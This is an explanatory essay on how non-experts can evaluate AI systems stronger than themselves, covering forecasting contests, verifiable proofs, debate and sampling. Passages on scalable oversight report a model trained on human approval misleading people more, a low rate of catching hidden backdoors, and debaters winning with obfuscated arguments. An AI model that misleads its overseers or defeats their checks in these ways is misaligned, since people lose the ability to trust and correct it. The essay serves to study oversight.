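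Suppose you have an Elo rating of 1,500 and score one point in eleven games against Anna, who scores one point in eleven against Boris. An expected score of 1/11 means a gap of 400 rating points, so Anna's rating should be about 1,900 and Boris's about 2,300. You are rated 800 points below Boris, so your expected score against him is 1/(1 + 10²), or one point in 101 games. Your games against Anna have helped to rate Boris, even though you have never played him and couldn't explain his moves. If you had played only Boris, you would probably have lost every game and learned only that he was much better than you.

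Ratings like these mean something because checkmate decides who wins. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, the engineer Chip Huyen recommends evaluating models that outperform the evaluator by measuring whether the work does its job, using models as judges, or comparing systems with one another. A well-known example of comparison is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Huyen points out that people can often say which of two songs they prefer when they couldn't give either a score.

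But a vote measures apparent quality. Huyen gives the example of asking whether mobile phone radiation is linked to brain tumours. If one answer is yes and the other is no, the vote shows which answer people prefer. Someone who asks a maths question and has to choose between two different answers has a similar problem, since they wouldn't have asked if they had known the answer.

### Forecasting contests

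In a forecasting contest, entrants give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. A good scoring rule rewards honest probabilities. Under the Brier score, for example, the penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50%, and 0.30 for saying 100%.

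Metaculus (2026) runs an ongoing test called FutureEval that compares AI systems with professional forecasters on questions about science, health, geopolitics and other subjects. Nobody knows the answers when the questions come out, so a model can't have learned them in training and no expert has to write an answer key.

The most recent results cover summer 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots, and gives the bots' scores against the professionals in each season so far:

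| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well. If they were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as big as this summer's about 93.5% of the time, so the result is a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The choice of bots also matters a great deal. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, far worse than the smaller bot team.

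AI systems have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, they took first, second and fifth place in September, the first win for an AI. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) likens tournament successes to exhibition results, which are weaker evidence than strict head-to-head tests. This caution is more convincing because its author works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, and so has an interest in making them look good.

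Stories about money need even more caution. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. It was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. With fair bets, the chance of multiplying money that much is at most about 1 in 55,000. But if a million people (an invented number) had each started with $35 and bet just as boldly, about 18 would have done it by luck. The developer may well be skilled, but people heard about this record because it was extraordinary, so it is weaker evidence than a test set up in advance.

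### When the outcome comes late or settles nothing

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) tried an AI forecaster on a new project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. Nobody can score a forecast about colds in 2040 until that year. Even then, people may disagree about the answer, because most people with a cold never see a doctor and there is no agreed way to count cases.

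Developers can evaluate AI forecasters sooner by testing them on past events. Hindustan Times describes how start-ups give their systems a snapshot of past data and ask about events that have since happened, which is impossible with a person who remembers the news. A developer can build a long track record this way in an afternoon, provided the model's training text doesn't contain the answers.

Other outcomes arrive promptly but are weaker evidence than they seem. In Levy's example, a mechanic replaces your brake pads and the new ones work well. You now know that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a patient who follows a model's treatment plan and recovers might have recovered anyway. Sometimes even experts can't agree on what the outcome was. Levy notes that they still dispute whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered mortality.

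A model's record also covers only one version of it. A developer can replace the model overnight and keep the name, whereas a surgeon with 20 good years behind her will be the same surgeon tomorrow. A good record at forecasting elections is also little evidence that a model can draft a will.

### When checking is easier than doing

Some work is hard to produce but easy to check, so you can judge it without waiting to see what happens. To find the two prime numbers that multiply to 1,022,117, you could divide it by each prime in turn, and you would succeed on the 169th. If somebody tells you the numbers are 1,009 and 1,013, you can confirm it with one multiplication. You don't need to know how they found the numbers or whether they are good at mathematics.

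You can often judge a computer program by running it, even if you could not have written it. Huyen calls this test *functional correctness*, meaning whether the work does what it is meant to do, and considers it the most reliable measure. For example, anyone can give 15 and 20 to a program that finds greatest common divisors and check that it returns 5.

A reliable check also makes an unreliable model much more useful. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time and you ask for ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If you had to pick one at random, your chance of getting a correct solution would still be 20%, but a test that recognises correct solutions raises it to 89%.

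Tests can miss errors. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a faulty program passed every test that one student wrote. Many kinds of work are also no easier to check than to do. Huyen points out that you may have to read a book to find out whether a well-written summary of it is accurate. She compares working only on tasks with measurable results to looking for a lost key under the lamppost.

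### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the strictest checks. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write both a mathematical statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones under fixed logical rules. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof, regardless of who wrote it or how well it is written.

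This leaves people with the smaller job of checking that the formal statement means what they intended, which can be harder than it sounds. In Lean's natural numbers, the whole numbers from zero up, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a familiar-looking formula may mean something else. A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. A theorem about every number that is both even and odd is true whatever it claims, because there are no such numbers. A formal statement with a page of definitions may contain a similar contradiction that nobody notices, and Lean will still accept the proof. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, but may be able to skip a proof of several hundred pages.

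The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows how software and human experts now divide the work of judging a proof. The conjecture implies that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved it in early November. Its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through it and understood it. The certificate means that software has checked every step, but it took experts to learn from the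 proof why the conjecture is true.

Nautilus says Liam Price's solution to Erdős problem 1196 concerned primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, such as 2, 3 and 5. Leading mathematicians had to take time to verify it. They would need much less time to check an amateur's solution if it came with a Lean proof of a statement that specialists had already written in Lean.

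People can also know that a theorem is true without anybody fully understanding the proof. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its proof dates from about 50 years ago, and the computer scientist Hector Zenil writes in Nautilus that no single mathematician can grasp it. People can only rerun the program behind it or have another program check it. A chatbot could explain such a proof in simpler terms, but Zenil points out that you would then have to trust the chatbot.

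### Asking questions you can't answer

If a computer can work out the answer, the person or model asking the question doesn't need to know it. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) used this to have weaker models test stronger ones. Each model wrote short programs and asked the others what the programs would output. Running the program gave the right answer, so no model had to act as judge. The rules also stopped models from repeating nearly identical questions.

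Gould and colleagues had four weaker models write questions over 50 rounds, then gave those questions to two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The questions clearly separated the two, and the ranking hardly changed when the stronger models joined and wrote questions too. In the full six-model game, Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the four weaker models, never wrote a question it could reliably answer itself.

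The ranking doesn't show which model is better at a particular task. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked below Sonnet 3.5, but it always got one question right that Sonnet 3.5 always got wrong. When Gould and colleagues kept only questions that a model could answer itself, most of the models did best on their own questions. The models might also all share a weakness that none of their questions test. Predicting a program's output is a narrow skill, and a model that can run code doesn't need it. To rate models on tax advice this way, someone would first need a program that gives the right answer to any tax question.

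### Two models argue before a judge

When the answer can't be computed, a novice can still listen to the arguments. Goldman suggests noticing whether one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. He treats quick, smooth replies as much weaker evidence, because a well-coached witness can give them too. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts who aren't good at debating. A language model's quick, smooth replies are no evidence of expertise, since it replies fluently to everything.

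*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two copies of the same model argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The copies are equally skilled at debating, so any advantage should come from arguing for the true answer. The judge doesn't need to find the flaw in a false argument, because the other debater has a strong incentive to point it out.

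In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate helps judges answer questions about stories they can't read. The debaters could read the story, and the judges could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Without any help, model judges chose the correct answer from two options 48% of the time, and human judges 60%. After a debate, accuracy rose to 76% for models and 88% for people. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, whereas Wen and colleagues found that training a single model on human approval made it mislead people more.

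A fairer test compares debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters and found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), AI systems argued about disputed factual claims, including some about COVID-19. People's judgments were up to about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single AI adviser.

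Debate does not always help a non-expert judge. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that giving people one argument for each side, with no chance for either side to reply, didn't help them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. The results were mixed when everyone had the same information and the debaters were more capable than the judge. This second case is more worrying for anyone reading an expert report, because a debater can easily quote a missing fact but can't as easily make up for the reader's lack of training.

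In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used Elo ratings to estimate how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability grows. They considered chains in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one. With a total gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in their debate game but only 10.0% of the time when the task was to catch a backdoor hidden in a program, and the rates were lower for larger gaps.

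Debate also has a problem that more skilful debaters might not solve. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can find. The honest debater may be sure that one of a thousand steps is wrong but unable to say which, so the judge has no good reason to believe them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a debate format in which an honest debater can win without much more computing power than the opponent. The proof needs an assumption about how sensitive the argument is to small errors in its parts, and it is unclear how often real arguments satisfy it.

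### A layperson working with a model

Most people who use a model just talk to it, without a second model arguing against it. To study this, researchers give non-experts a model and a set of difficult questions to which experts know the answers. The non-experts try to get as close to the experts' answers as they can.

Early results were encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who answered hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model alone or people without it. Huyen attributes this to methods such as testing the model for consistency and comparing several of its answers to the same question.

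*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse result from 1,298 people in the UK. Each person read a description of a medical problem and had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it. Doctors had already set the correct answers. When the models were given the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

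Bowman and colleagues' participants had a complete question and a short list of possible answers, whereas Bean and colleagues' participants had to decide which symptoms to mention and then which of the model's suggestions to believe. They often left out important details or overlooked the right condition when the model had named it. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But we can't assume that people who use a model will do as well as the model does on medical questions.

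### Tests that anyone can run

The easiest way for readers to check a model before trusting it in an unfamiliar field is to test it in a field they know well. A piano tuner can ask about piano tuning and will recognise a wrong answer that would fool an expert in another field. The questions should be obscure, because models seldom get wrong what thousands of texts explain correctly.

The tuner shouldn't expect the same error rate in neurosurgery. Some of the model's habits are more likely to carry over, such as whether it admits when it can't answer, whether its references support its claims, and whether it drops a correct answer when someone disputes it.

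Another method is to plant errors and see how many a checker finds. Planting them doesn't require much expertise, because it is easier to create an error than to find one. Anyone can take a reliable medical leaflet and change 5 mg to 50 mg. The checker can be a model or a person, and should not know where the errors are.

You can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose you plant 20 errors in a report, and the checker finds 15 of them along with nine real errors. The checker caught 75% of the planted errors, so if real ones are equally hard to find, the report had about 9/0.75, or 12, and three are left. But real errors may be much harder to find than yours. If the checker catches only 30% of them, the report had 30 real errors, and 21 are left. It also helps to count the correct statements the checker objects to, because many such objections will take up a lot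 of your time.

### A random sample for an expert

Expert time is expensive, but an expert can estimate how often a model goes wrong by checking a random sample of its answers. Suppose a specialist checks 60 answers chosen at random from thousands and finds no faults. If 5% of all the answers were faulty, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would be 0.95^60, or 4.6%. You can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 5%. When the specialist finds no faults, dividing 3 by the number of answers checked gives nearly the same limit. If the specialist finds one fault in the 60, the limit rises to about 7.7%.

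The sample has to be random. If the seller picks the 60 answers, they may be the 60 best, and if you pick the ones that look doubtful, you will miss the well-hidden faults. The specialist also has to be able to recognise a fault, or finding none in 60 answers will mean very little.

You can sample a single long report in the same way. Suppose a report makes 300 claims and an expert finds nothing wrong with a random 60. The other 240 could still contain up to 13 errors, at the same level of confidence. If the model misread one source and got all ten claims from it wrong, the sample has a 90% chance of including at least one of them. But if the only error is one wrong dose, the sample has an 80% chance of missing it. Anyone about to take the drug should therefore ask a pharmacist about the dose, even if the expert found no errors in the sample.
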